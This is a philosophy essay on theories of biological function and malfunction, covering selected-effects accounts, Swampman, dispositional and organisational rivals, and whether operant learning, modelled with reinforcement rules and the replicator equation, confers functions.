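Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to make Millikan's answer look implausible. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and would eagerly walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Neander's theory gives the more natural result that the state represents red. Millikan accepts her theory's result for the kimu and argues that what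 a state represents can differ from what triggers it. She thinks a tortoise can represent a plant as food even though it cannot see that the plant is nourishing.

The two proposals conflict as theories of what R represents, but much less as claims about functions, because the frog's visual system and its tongue mechanism are different parts. The visual system's function can be to respond to small dark moving things, while the tongue mechanism's function is to get food. If a frog swallows a pellet, the tongue mechanism has failed to get food, even though a vet would find no fault in the eyes or the tongue. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* allows for such cases by arguing that an organism's mistakes are not just a kind of malfunction.

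The dispute about content continues. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the indeterminacy problem and finds none of them satisfactory. Nicholas Agar combined the candidates and proposed that R represents small dark moving *food*. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau doubt that the states of a creature as simple as a frog must have one exact content. Their doubt is plausible for frogs but would be much harder to accept for human beliefs.

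### Davies's argument against malfunction

Everyone in that dispute assumes that a defective part still has its function. The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued that a selection-history theorist is not entitled to assume this.

Davies bases his argument on which property selection spreads. Near Manchester before 1850, pale lichen covered the tree trunks and hid pale peppered moths from birds. Industrial soot then killed the lichen and blackened the bark, and by the end of the century the population had gone from 99 per cent pale to 99 per cent dark. Selection spread dark wings, not wing colouring in general, since the pale moths also had coloured wings and the birds ate them. Davies concludes that only wings with the favoured property, darkness, belong to the type whose function is to hide moths on sooty bark.

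The argument is the same for hearts. Selection spread hearts that could pump, so the type with the function of pumping consists of hearts that can pump. A heart that cannot pump, whether through disease or a defect from birth, is outside the type. It therefore does not have the function of pumping and cannot malfunction. Assigning the function to a broader type that includes the failures would also bring in the variants that were selected against, so every pale wing would count as a failed dark wing. Davies applies the argument to Buller's weak theory as well, because that theory also bases a type's function on the tokens that contributed to fitness. He does not offer a better account of malfunction, and he thinks people who want a purely scientific picture of living things should do without the notion.

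Defenders of selection histories have replied that Davies's argument goes too far when applied to hearts that fail late in life. A heart that pumped for sixty years had the favoured property and belonged to the type. Davies must also claim that it left the type when it lost that property, but the definition of a selected effect doesn't imply this. But this reply doesn't help with hearts that were defective from the beginning, and Millikan and Neander both meant their theories to cover malformed organs as well as injured ones.

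The better reply is to define types by descent. Neander and Alex Rosenberg suggest tracing a trait's lineage through the mechanisms of inheritance and dividing it wherever selection for an effect begins or ends. A token has the function of producing an effect if it falls within a stretch of the lineage where there was selection for that effect, even if the token can't produce it. Selection can occur even when some members of the lineage fail. The genes that made good hearts common also produced some bad ones in every generation, but they spread because their effects were good on average.

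This answers Davies's worry about the losing variants. A pale moth of 1840 had no ancestors that selection favoured for hiding on soot, so its wings are not failed dark wings. A malformed heart does descend from hearts that selection favoured for pumping, so it is a failed pump. The first dark moth is a harder case because its wings descended from pale wings, which selection had favoured for hiding moths on lichen, and dark wings are bad at that. Judged by descent, the dark wings that later took over the population were malfunctioning when they first appeared. We can avoid this result by describing the function as hiding the moth from birds, which dark wings did well on sooty bark. But then the verdict depends on how general a description we choose, which is the same difficulty as in the frog example.

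Descent alone is also not enough. A person's lungs come from ancestors who had hearts, but that does not make the lungs hearts. If the ability to pump cannot settle which new organ continues the line of hearts, another condition must, and Millikan's is that the organ was produced in approximately the same way as its predecessors. In Holt-Oram syndrome, mutations in a single gene, TBX5, cause deformities of the arms and hands and usually a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The heart still pumps, though less well, and the rest of it develops much as hearts usually do, so it is reasonable to count it as a defective heart. If development went so wrong that it left only a lump of tissue, the lump would not count as a heart, even a defective one.

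Millikan accepts that there is no sharp line between a malformed organ and a lump of misplaced tissue. That vagueness does little harm, since medicine has borderline cases too. But Davies has shown that a history of success does not by itself determine which present items the standard applies to. The items must also resemble their predecessors in structure or development.

### Conditions, situations and rates

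A part can fail to perform its function when nothing is wrong with it. Even healthy lungs do not supply oxygen under water. Millikan handles such cases with the idea of Normal conditions, capitalised to mark a technical sense. A Normal condition, such as air for lungs, is one we have to mention to explain how an item's predecessors performed their function on the occasions that led to the survival of items of that kind.

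Normal conditions may be rare. Meeting an egg is a normal condition for a sperm, because the few sperm that met eggs explain why sperm exist now. The idea of normal conditions also explains why losing an ability is not always a defect. Adults have lost the infant's instinct to suckle, but suckling helped their ancestors only in infancy.

In later work, Millikan doubts that there are many malfunctions in a strict sense. In most cases, she would rather say that an item fails because conditions are not Normal. Suppose radiation disturbs an embryo's development and leaves it with a heart that cannot pump unaided. Most people would say the heart is malfunctioning, whereas on Millikan's view it developed under abnormal conditions. She may be right about the cause, but doctors also need to know whether the trouble is now in the heart, which they would treat, or in the air the patient is breathing,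 in which case they would move the patient. It therefore seems better to keep "malfunction" for items that could not do their job even if their present surroundings were Normal.

Garson and Gualtiero Piccinini have added that a part has to perform its function at the right rate in the right situation. A heart that beats 180 times a minute is working well in a sprinter and badly in someone asleep. Their note *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance* (2011) introduced what Piccinini believed to be the first theory of function to cover this, and the full version followed in 2014. Roughly, the theory holds that

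- functions are contributions to survival or inclusive fitness that are not negligible,
- the appropriate situations for a function are the typical ones in which the trait makes such a contribution,
- the appropriate rates are those at which the contribution is adequate in these situations, and
- dysfunction is the inability to perform the function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation.

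The last clause mentions inability because a part may be idle without being defective. An empty stomach is not digesting, but it is still able to. *Context and neural function* draws the same distinction for parts of the brain, which may be able to perform several functions while performing only one, or none.

Boorse's biostatistical theory identifies functions with what parts typically contribute to survival and reproduction. Garson and Piccinini revised it to answer criticisms by Elselijn Kingma. Their version does not mention selection, but a selection-history theorist can adapt it by using what ancestral parts contributed instead. The appropriate situations are then much the same as Millikan's Normal conditions, and the appropriate rates are those at which ancestral hearts helped in such conditions.

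A historical substitute for "adequate" is harder to find. Selection depends on how variants compare. The bears with thick coats left more offspring than the others, but the thin coats had worked well enough to keep bears alive for generations. Suppose the thick coat takes over and a cub is then born with the old thin one. We can infer from this history that the cub's coat is worse at keeping bears warm than the coats that prevailed, but not whether it is defective or only below average. A theorist could draw the line at the poorest performance that still helped to keep the trait in existence, though biologists could seldom say where that was.

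### The mouse and the silent hawk

A case from Winning, with a second mouse added, shows the difference between a broken part and an intact part in a changed environment. Over many generations, a population of mice has evolved hearing that is especially sensitive to one band of frequencies, because the hawks that hunt them make noise mainly in that band. The mice have gained almost nothing from hearing other sounds. Then a mutation makes some of the hawks nearly silent in that band, and a mouse does not hear one of them approaching. An infection has destroyed the second mouse's inner ear, and an ordinary noisy hawk catches that mouse.

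Neither mouse gets a warning, but only the second has a broken ear. If both were put back among noisy hawks, only the first would hear them coming. A noisy predator is a Normal condition for these mice's ears because earlier ears saved their owners by picking up that noise. The first mouse's ear can do its job in Normal conditions, and it failed because the hawk was quiet.

Winning thinks the history of selection doesn't justify this verdict. We can describe the task that selection favoured the ear for as detecting hawks, noisy hawks, predators, or sounds in general. The first mouse's ear is malfunctioning too if the task was to detect hawks, but not if it was to detect noisy hawks. The same mice survived whichever description we choose. Winning adds that Neander's rule about levels doesn't help, since these descriptions differ in how general they are, not in their place in a chain of mechanisms.

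This is correct for some of the descriptions. A mouse detects hawks by detecting their noise, but it does not in the same way detect predators by detecting hawks. The verdict on the silent hawk, however, needs only the step from the hawk to its noise, and that step does belong to a chain of mechanisms. Neander's later requirement gives the same result, because no ancestral ear could detect a silent hawk and so selection could not have favoured ears for doing it. The choice between hawks and predators remains open. It would matter, for example, in deciding whether an ear that detected a noisy owl was performing its function or was merely useful by luck.

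On theories that count only recent selection, the standard for a part can also change over time while the part stays the same. If silent hawks became common and mice with keener ears survived them, selection would eventually favour hearing fainter sounds. An ear exactly like the first mouse's could then be defective in a mouse born later.

### What "normative" means here

Philosophers often call functions normative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of selected effects usually mean only that the notion of function allows for malfunction, and Millikan and Garson both use the word this way. They don't mean that parts ought to perform their functions in the way that people ought to keep promises. In this sense, calling a kidney defective describes it but doesn't imply that anyone should treat it. If a tapeworm's hooks no longer grip the gut, they are failing at their function,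 but nobody has a duty to repair them. To conclude that a surgeon ought to repair a heart, we need a further premise, such as that the patient wants to live.

The notion is useful in science even in this sense. In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson reports Neander's argument about physiology. Bodies of the same species vary a great deal, and physiologists cannot describe each one separately, so they describe a body in which every part can perform its function. Neander thinks selected effects are a good way to make sense of this idea of normal functioning. Physiologists can use such a description without thinking that the body it describes is admirable or that it exists.

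Davies objects that this is no norm at all. He finds it hard to see how the processes that preserved a trait could impose a norm of performance on later instances of it. The pumping of earlier hearts may explain why a patient has a heart, but it does not seem to follow that this heart should pump too. If "should" expresses a demand, Davies is right, and defenders of the thin sense can agree with him. They claim that biologists can compare a heart with the predecessors whose success explains its presence, and that it may fall short. Biologists could compare it with countless other things, but this comparison is less arbitrary than most because it involves the effect that explains why there are hearts. Some philosophers would still refuse to call this a norm, but that is mostly a disagreement about the word, since they use "normative" only for statements that entail an "ought" without further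 premises.

Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, wants functions to supply more. He takes from Neander the idea that a function is an evaluative standard which an item could fail to meet all the time, even in ideal circumstances. A good eye sees well, and a good knife cuts well. Burelli argues that such standards are independent of morality, and the thin sense allows for this, since someone can be good at being an assassin. But he also holds that functional standards sometimes conflict with moral ones and can be important enough to override them, as perhaps with soldiers. A history of selection cannot establish that they are that important. If a soldier's effectiveness ever outweighs a moral rule, the reason must be the value of what the soldier protects. The functional standard itself requires little. In Burelli's example of a polar bear at the equator, the fur meets the standard by retaining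 heat, even though the bear dies of heatstroke.

Winning argues that selection is not enough to set any standard, because it leaves open how general the standard is. He proposes that the standard comes from how the organism is organised now. Even an organism without a nervous system responds to some differences in itself and its surroundings and ignores others, and in his view it sets a norm when it enforces a standard of this kind internally. This would settle how general the standard is, but it makes it hard to say when the enforcing mechanism has itself gone wrong. If damage changes what the mechanism enforces, we need a reason to say that it now enforces the wrong standard rather than a new one. The mechanism's history could provide one, but Winning meant to find the standard in the organism as it is now.

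The thin sense also raises a problem for selection-history theorists. Millikan has argued that definitions based only on an item's current dispositions cannot account for malfunction. However, if a standard is only a comparison that an item can fail, a theory may be able to provide one without mentioning selection. Boorse compares a part with what is typical of its kind. *Teleological Functions* compares a part's rate of working with the rate the organism's goals require, and counts it as an advantage that neuroscientists do not need to know the history of selection. Selection-history theorists therefore have to show why we should compare a heart with ancestral hearts instead.

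## Whether a function needs a history

We can compare a heart with ancestral hearts only if it has ancestors, and philosophers have invented creatures whose hearts have none. In his 1976 criticism of Wright, Boorse imagined a population of rabbits that came into existence by accident, and claimed that their parts would still have functions. Most later discussion has been about Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning reduces Davidson's body to its elements while he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy moves into Davidson's house and seems to go on writing his articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

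Davidson used the story to make a point about thought. He held that the copy cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and that the sounds it makes mean nothing. What it lacks, in his view, is a personal past. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984, but what mattered to her was the missing evolutionary past. This is also what matters for the double's organs, and it leads to an argument against selection-history theories:

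1. Swampman's heart pumps blood and keeps him alive exactly as Davidson's heart did.
2. Nobody designed this heart and no ancestors passed it on, so it has no history of selection.
3. According to selection-history theories, an item without such a history has no function.
4. These theories therefore imply that Swampman's heart does not have the function of pumping blood.
5. But it does have that function, so the theories are false.

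The first two steps are part of the story, and the third follows from the definitions. The coincidence matters because, if a machine had copied Davidson, the new heart would be a copy of one that selection had favoured, and Millikan's definition might well give it a function. Without such copying, defenders of the theory have to deny step 5 or show that it doesn't refute the theory.

### Three replies

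Neander denies step 5 and tries to explain why it seems true. In nature, anything as intricately organised as an eye is the result of selection, so people habitually infer a function from the appearance of design. This habit misleads them in a story where the appearance is an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a supporting example from Dretske, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Tercel, identical except that its fuel gauge does not move with the amount of fuel. Dretske thinks we have no basis for calling the gauge broken, though we may want to, because nobody designed it to do anything.

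The gauge example is better evidence about malfunction than about function. The gauge does nothing for the car, so it is easy to agree that it has no function. Swampman's heart keeps him alive, which is why it seems to have the function of pumping.

Accepting that Swampman's heart has no function also has awkward consequences, and Millikan describes several in *On Swampkinds* (1996). Swampman is neither strong nor weak, because these words compare a creature with its biological group and he has none. His organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to someone's interests. Millikan writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. If Swampman's arteries clog ten years later and he has a heart attack, nothing in him has malfunctioned on this view, although a surgeon would treat him exactly as she would have treated Davidson.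 Theorists who also keep Cummins's notion of function, as Godfrey-Smith does, can say that pumping is the causal role of Swampman's heart and that he will die without it, but they still cannot say that the heart is supposed to pump.

A different reply is that intuitions about Swampman do not settle the question. Philosophers often compare him with XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of different molecules. People in 1700 might have called it water, but they would have been wrong, because water is H₂O. If a theory of function likewise describes what functions really are, we should judge it by how well it accounts for actual hearts, and then accept what it implies about Swampman's heart.

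This comparison works only if a shared history does for living things what shared molecules do for water, and Millikan argues that it does. She calls a group a real kind if what we learn from some members reliably holds for others, and does so for a reason. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because their genes are copies from a common stock and selection keeps weeding out harmful mutations. Davidson and the reader belong to one such kind, the human species. Davidson and Swampman belong to another, whose members are alike because they have the same inner constitution. But no real kind narrower than physical objects in general contains both the reader and Swampman. If humans salivate, Davidson probably does, and so does his exact copy. However, we can draw this conclusion about Swampman only because he is a copy of Davidson, since nothing about humans as such connects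 them with him.

This shows that Swampman is not human, but it leaves open whether his heart has a function. Bird wings and insect wings have no winged ancestor in common, yet both are for flying, so things can share a function without sharing a lineage. Swampman's heart might likewise count as a pump. One objection is that classifying organs by what they can do now would include Swampman's kidneys but exclude the failed kidneys of people on dialysis. That is a good reason not to define kidneys by their present powers, but a theory could still allow more than one way to acquire a function. Neander also appealed to real natures in 1996, but the appeal fits her position less well than Millikan's, because she had defended her theory as an analysis of biologists' concept of function. People's judgements about imaginary cases are normally evidence about their concepts.

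Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), treats teleosemantics as a scientific identification but draws a different conclusion. He had been willing to override intuitions about Swampman until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Swamppeople might be conscious, but so are cows, and most people accept killing cows painlessly for meat. On this common view, killing humans is worse because they make plans and form relationships. Teleosemantics seems to imply that Swamppeople can do neither, since none of their states represent anything, yet it would clearly be wrong to eat them.

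Papineau's solution is to distinguish the role that everyday thinking assigns to beliefs from the states that fill it. Teleosemantics claims that states with a selection history fill this role in the actual world. Other states could fill it in an imaginary world with Swamppeople, and our moral concern depends on whether the role is filled. Similarly, a traveller dying of thirst would not refuse a pool of XYZ, but this is no objection to the theory that water is H₂O. A selection-history theorist can also say that selected effects fill the role of functions in actual living things, so an imaginary heart with no selection history is not a counterexample.

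This reply saves the theory by limiting it to what functions have turned out to be, not what they must be. Papineau accepts that the theory would be false if there were plenty of actual Swamppeople. He also has to explain why we should classify things by their history if we care about their role. He answers that history is informative when we know little about how something works now. Knowing that a spinning wheel began as a bicycle, for example, explains why it is awkward for spinning. But that makes history useful as evidence about present powers, and evidence of a function need not be what the function consists in. Papineau adds that selection reveals the real purposes of our mental states, but that won't persuade anyone who doubts that purposes depend on history.

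Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that Swampman can't be dismissed as fictitious, because a similar objection can be made without a fictitious creature. This seems right for functions at least. Suppose a mutation gives one mouse an enzyme that breaks down a local poison. No earlier mouse had the enzyme, so in this mouse it has no selected effect, however often it saves the animal's life. Real cases of this kind must have occurred many times. Papineau allows that a theory can override our judgement about a few actual cases if it brings enough simplicity and unity elsewhere. Useful new traits are rare compared with inherited ones, so a selection-history theorist can reasonably call the enzyme a lucky benefit that will become a function in the mouse's descendants, though having to say this still counts against the theory.

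### Functions as dispositions

John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter (1987) proposed a forward-looking theory. On their account, an effect of a part is its function if it gives the part's owner a propensity to survive in its natural habitat. A propensity is a kind of disposition, and a disposition can exist without being exercised. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and sweat glands keep the function of cooling the body through a winter in which they never cool it. The mouse's enzyme has a function as soon as it appears. So does Swampman's heart, because it disposes him to stay alive.

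The theory includes a natural habitat because almost any organ is useless somewhere, but it is hard to say what Swampman's natural habitat is. He has none if a natural habitat is where a creature's ancestors lived. If it is wherever the creature is now, the gills of a stranded fish have no function. The theorist can choose suitable surroundings for Swampman, such as Davidson's house, but then needs a reason for the choice that does not depend on the past.

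Malfunction raises the same problem as it does for Cummins's theory. A heart too malformed to pump gives its owner no propensity to survive, so on this theory it lacks the function of pumping. A defender could again appeal to what other hearts can do, but this requires a way to decide which organs count as hearts. If descent decides it, the theory depends on history after all. If structure or position in the body decides it, the malformed heart is judged by what is typical of such organs, much as in Boorse's account.

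A theory based on survival must also account for traits that help an animal's kin but harm the animal itself. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but the sting protects the colony. Bigelow and Pargetter could include such traits by counting contributions to inclusive fitness as well as to survival, but they would then need to explain why fitness is the right measure. A selection-history theorist can answer that contributions to fitness explain why animals have the traits they do.

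Mitchell's *Function, Fitness and Disposition* makes a similar objection, that the forward-looking account doesn't address the explanatory question philosophers developed etiological theories to answer. A heart's disposition to keep its owner alive next year does not explain why the heart is there, and anyone who appeals to earlier hearts instead is already giving an etiological explanation.

### Functions in self-maintaining systems

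Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) try to explain a part's presence by its effects without appealing to selection. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* defines functions as causal relations that are subject to closure in a self-maintaining system. Closure here means that the parts depend on one another in a circle. The heart drives blood to the lungs and gut, which load it with oxygen and nutrients, and some of that blood feeds the muscle of the heart. More exactly, a trait has a function in a system if

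- it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system,
- that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait, and
- the system is differentiated, with distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

The last condition excludes a candle flame. Its heat melts the wax and draws in the air that keeps it burning, but the flame has no separate parts with separate jobs. The heart's thumping normally fails the first condition because it maintains nothing. Later versions, such as Bich's, describe closure in terms of constraints, such as blood vessels, which channel a process without being used up in it. Garson has objected that this kind of closure also occurs in many simple systems that nobody would call alive.

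The organisational account takes its standard for parts from what the organism needs to go on existing. The heart, for example, has to deliver a certain amount of blood. A heart with a hole in its septum still helps to maintain the body, but less than the body needs. Complete failure is harder to describe. A dialysis patient's body may keep the kidneys alive although they do nothing in return. Such kidneys fail the first condition, so they seem to have no function to fail at. One could point to what they did before the illness, but kidneys that never worked have no such past, and we would have to compare them with other people's.

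Reproduction raises another difficulty, which Craig Delancey pressed in 2006. As Saborido and colleagues put it, self-maintaining organisations are typically individual organisms, and reproductive traits do not maintain the individual. Sperm, for example, do not help to keep the man who produces them alive. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, answer that the organisation can extend across generations. Sperm help to continue it in a child, whose body may later make sperm too. This is a natural solution, but it brings the account close to Buller's weak theory, because a man's testes are now part of a system that includes his ancestors, and they are there partly because his ancestors' testes worked.

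Critics have argued that the organisational account was historical even before this extension. Mossio and colleagues want it to explain why the bearer of a function exists, and they describe it as combining the etiological and dispositional perspectives. But a heartbeat cannot explain why the heart exists at the moment of that beat. The heart exists at noon partly because its earlier beats sent oxygen to its own muscle. If the heart's function has to explain why the heart exists, that function depends on what the heart did earlier. The theory is then etiological in the broad sense, though the relevant history is the survival of one organ and not the success of one variant over another.

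A defender might reply that the function depends only on the circle as it stands now, since Mossio and colleagues base functions on a system's current organisation. On this reading, Swampman's heart has a function from the first instant. But at that instant the heart is there because of the lightning, not because of its pumping. On the historical reading, the heart has no function when Swampman appears and acquires one within minutes, once he would have died without its beating. That seems easier to accept than a heart that can never acquire a function by keeping its owner alive. It also means that two physically identical hearts can differ in function because of their pasts, so anyone who finds this absurd in selection-history theories should find it equally absurd here.

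### The charge that selection does no work

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that functions should not be explained by selection. Two of their four objections concern how selected-effects theories classify traits. If a trait has a function merely because ancestors passed it on, then the red colour of heart muscle and the shape of a person's ears both have functions. The theories would also be unable to distinguish an ostrich wing's old role in flight from its present uses in balance and display. They would count wisdom teeth as functional even in the roughly one quarter of people whose wisdom teeth come through crooked or get stuck.

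These objections apply only to what García-Valdecasas and Deacon call "bare" versions of the theory, which do not require selection *for* the effect. It is doubtful whether anyone holds a bare version. Buller thinks the short formulations abbreviate Neander's and Millikan's fuller definitions, which exclude the heart's redness because it did not help hearts to spread. To handle the ostrich wing and wisdom teeth, a theory must limit how old the selection can be, as several versions already do.

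García-Valdecasas and Deacon reply that a trait succeeds because it benefits something, so its function must come from the benefit, and selection only preserves traits that already have one. A selection-history theorist can agree that the benefit comes first, since Neander's definition already includes a contribution to fitness. The definition also requires selection in order to exclude lucky benefits such as the life-saving thump.

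The remaining objections apply to every version of the theory. García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that natural selection does no physical work. It only filters variants, and organisms have to spend energy to produce the surplus it needs. An animal stays alive because its parts do work against the general tendency of ordered systems to run down, and selection does not explain how they do it. Looking for the source of functions in the past then leads to a regress, because present hearts owe their function to the success of earlier hearts, which owed theirs to still earlier ones.

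The best reply is that the definitions already refer to this work. Both Neander's and Millikan's require that earlier hearts *did* something, and pumping takes energy. Selection determines which of the things they did counts as the function, and it doesn't have to do any pumping. The regress stops for a similar reason. The definitions require that earlier hearts pumped and that this helped them to spread, but not that pumping was already their function. A simple pulsing vessel may have moved fluid a little better than its rivals without yet having the function of doing so. Garson accepts this consequence, saying that nothing in biology has a function until it has gone through a few rounds of selection. So a theorist who stops the regress this way has to treat the first vessel like the mouse's enzyme, as useful but without a function.

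The criticism is partly right, because if a heart's function depends on what happened to other hearts long ago, having that function does nothing to move the blood. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, concedes that selected functions lack this kind of causal efficacy, but argues that they can still play a significant part in physiologists' explanations of how complex systems operate. Physiologists use selected functions to describe a normal body, even though the muscle and valves explain how blood moves in a particular patient.

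Biologists' usage supports both sides. Garson notes that when biologists say zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, they often mean to explain why zebras have stripes. But he also reports in *The Strangeness of Functions* that when he asks biologists what functions are, they often answer that a trait's function is just what it does. García-Valdecasas and Deacon are right that the second use calls for an account of present causes, but this doesn't show that such an account can replace an explanation of why the stripes are there.

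Their own proposal is to identify functions with work that an organism does from moment to moment. They compare this work with the velocity of a projectile. A projectile covers no distance in an instant, but its velocity at that instant is the value that distance divided by time, Δx/Δt, approaches as Δt shrinks towards zero. They argue that the work by which an organism resists decay likewise has a direction and a size at each moment. For a mammal keeping warm, one could compare how fast it spends energy on producing heat with how fast heat escapes from its skin.

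García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that the proposal needs further analysis to meet the objections raised against Cummins's theory, and malfunction is likely to be among the hardest. A heart that pumps through a narrowed valve may work much harder than a healthy one and still deliver too little blood. To say that this heart is failing, we need to know how much blood it should deliver, and we can't work that out from how much energy it uses. Passive traits are a problem too. A bear's coat keeps the bear warm by slowing heat loss, without doing any work.

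## How learning gives behaviour new functions

On a selection-history theory, a useful mutation has no function in the first animal that carries it. A learned habit also begins in a single animal and often disappears when that animal dies, so natural selection may never act on it. But several defenders of these theories hold that a habit can gain a function within a few days, because they regard some learning as itself a selection process.

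### A rat learns to press a lever

Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, describes a rat called Eric in a Skinner box, a chamber that psychologists use to study how animals learn. The box has a light and a lever, and pressing the lever brings food when the light is on. Eric learns as follows:

1. He has several behaviours available, such as roaming, sniffing and pressing the lever, and he has no strong tendency towards any of them.
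2. By chance he presses the lever while the light is on, and food appears.
3. The food raises the probability that he will press the lever the next time the light is on.
4. Further presses bring more food and raise the probability again, until he presses regularly when the light comes on.

Psychologists call this operant conditioning. If the food stops coming, the habit weakens, which they call extinction.

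Eric the rat presses a lever when a light comes on because pressing has brought him food. Levers and lights played no part in the evolution of rats, so his ancestors did not leave more offspring by behaving this way. As Garson points out, we are citing a past effect of a behaviour to explain why it exists now, just as we cite pumping to explain why there are hearts. Millikan had already written in 1984 that behaviours learned by trial and error "have as direct proper functions to produce that reward". Papineau (1987) made a similar claim, as did Godfrey-Smith (1992), who held that a learned characteristic can have a function whenever an animal's cognitive system keeps it because of its consequences.

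Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, defends these claims without relying on how closely learning resembles evolution. Philosophers accept that natural selection creates functions because it distinguishes functions from accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. Learning does the same for Eric's habit. Each press also makes the lever click, but Eric does not press because of the clicks, so they are an accident. He keeps pressing because earlier presses brought food. If an injured paw makes his presses too weak to move the lever, their function is still to get food. Garson concludes that anyone who accepts natural selection as a source of functions for these reasons should accept trial and error too. He does not claim that animals learn most of their behaviour this way, or that they can learn just anything.

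### Dretske's recruited indicators

Pressing the lever in the dark gets Eric nothing, so he also has to learn when to press. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives an account of what this kind of learning does inside an animal. Suppose Eric's visual system already enters a state, C, when and only when the light is on. In Dretske's terms, C *indicates* the light. Before training, C had no particular influence on Eric's paws. Learning connects C, rather than some other state, to the pressing movement because C was present when pressing was rewarded.

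Dretske calls this recruiting an indicator. C now has the function of indicating that the light is on, and it can fail at this. If a reflection from the experimenter's watch later sets C off, C represents the light as on when it is off.

Eric presses at a given moment because the light came on and produced C. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. He distinguishes it from the structuring cause, which is that C used to accompany the light at times when pressing brought food. The structuring cause explains why C leads to pressing at all. Dretske wanted to show how the meaning of an inner state could help explain what an animal does, and here the fact that C indicated the light helps explain how Eric's brain came to be wired as it is. Artiga calls the proposal attractive but notes that Kim and Saidel have raised difficulties for it.

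Indicating that the light is on is not quite a selected effect of C, because C does not cause the light to be on. A selection-history theorist can restate C's function as causing a press in response to the light. Even if learning is a new source of functions, though, there is still a dispute about how to describe them, as there was with the frog. For Dretske, C represents the light, whereas on Millikan's theory C would represent that a press will now bring food, since that is the condition under which pressing succeeds.

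### The arithmetic of reward

How similar are learning and natural selection? One can compare them mathematically, using a rule that the economist John Cross adapted from earlier psychological models. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that an animal performs behaviour *i* on a given trial, and let *uᵢ* be the reward for doing so, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the animal performs *i*, then

- *pᵢ* rises by *uᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and
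- the probability *pⱼ* of each other behaviour *j* falls by *uᵢpⱼ*.

A large reward therefore changes the probabilities a lot, and a reward of 0 doesn't change them. They still add up to 1, because the other probabilities together fall by exactly as much as the probability of *i* rises.

To find the expected change in *pᵢ*, we average over everything the animal might do. With probability *pᵢ* it performs *i*, and *pᵢ* rises by *uᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). With probability *pⱼ* it performs some other behaviour *j*, and *pᵢ* falls by *uⱼpᵢ*. So

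expected change in *pᵢ* = *pᵢuᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) − *pᵢ* × (sum of *pⱼuⱼ* over the other behaviours)

The first term contains −*pᵢ* × *pᵢuᵢ*, which is just what the sum needs to cover every behaviour, including *i*. That complete sum is the mean reward, so

expected change in *pᵢ* = *pᵢ*(*uᵢ* − mean *u*)

A behaviour tends to become more likely if its reward is above the animal's current average, and less likely if it is below. For the bears with thick coats, the equation *p'* = *p·w* / (mean *w*) implies that *p* changes by *p*(*w* − mean *w*) / (mean *w*) in each generation. This has the same form as the learning rule, with fitness in place of reward, except that it is divided by the mean. The replicator equation, the standard equation for evolution by selection in continuous time, has no such division and matches the learning rule exactly.

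Suppose Eric is equally likely to press, roam or sniff when the light is on, and the rewards are 1/2, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 1/6. The expected change in the probability of pressing is 1/3 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 1/9, which raises it from 33.3 to 44.4 per cent. The expected change for roaming and for sniffing is 1/3 × (0 − 1/6) = −1/18, which lowers each to 27.8 per cent.

The figure of 44.4 per cent is an average over the possible outcomes, and no single rat would move to it. One time in three, Eric presses, and the probability of pressing jumps to 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3. Otherwise he gets nothing and it stays at 1/3. A second rewarded press would take him to 5/6 and a third to 11/12. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied a learning model of this type in a continuous-time limit, where each trial has a smaller effect and trials follow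 one another more quickly. They showed that the random jumps average out in this limit and learning follows the replicator equation.

The result holds for more than one learning rule. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) studied learners who know little about their situation and receive little feedback. They found a large variety of rules under which some aspect of the learner's performance improves from one period to the next, and all of these rules are related to the replicator equation.

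But the likeness has limits. A behaviour with a probability of 0 stays at 0 under Cross's rule, so the rule describes how an animal chooses among the behaviours it already has, not how it comes up with new ones. The same is true of the replicator equation, but in evolution mutation supplies new variants, and an account of learning needs some source of new behaviours. More importantly, *p* means different things in the two cases. For bears it is a share of a population whose members have parents and offspring, while for Eric it is one animal's tendency to act. The mathematics does not show whether later presses are descendants of earlier ones, and critics have concentrated on this point.

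### Kingsbury's objection

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, starts from David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn's definition of selection as repeated cycles in which items vary, copy themselves, and interact with the environment in ways that cause some to leave more copies than others. Kingsbury allows the copying to be imperfect. Like Millikan, she thinks a copy must share some properties with the original that it would have lacked if the original had lacked them. She also requires that the original cause the copy to exist. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, if last week's food gave someone the energy to find this week's, the food now in that person's gut may meet these conditions without being a copy of what was there before.

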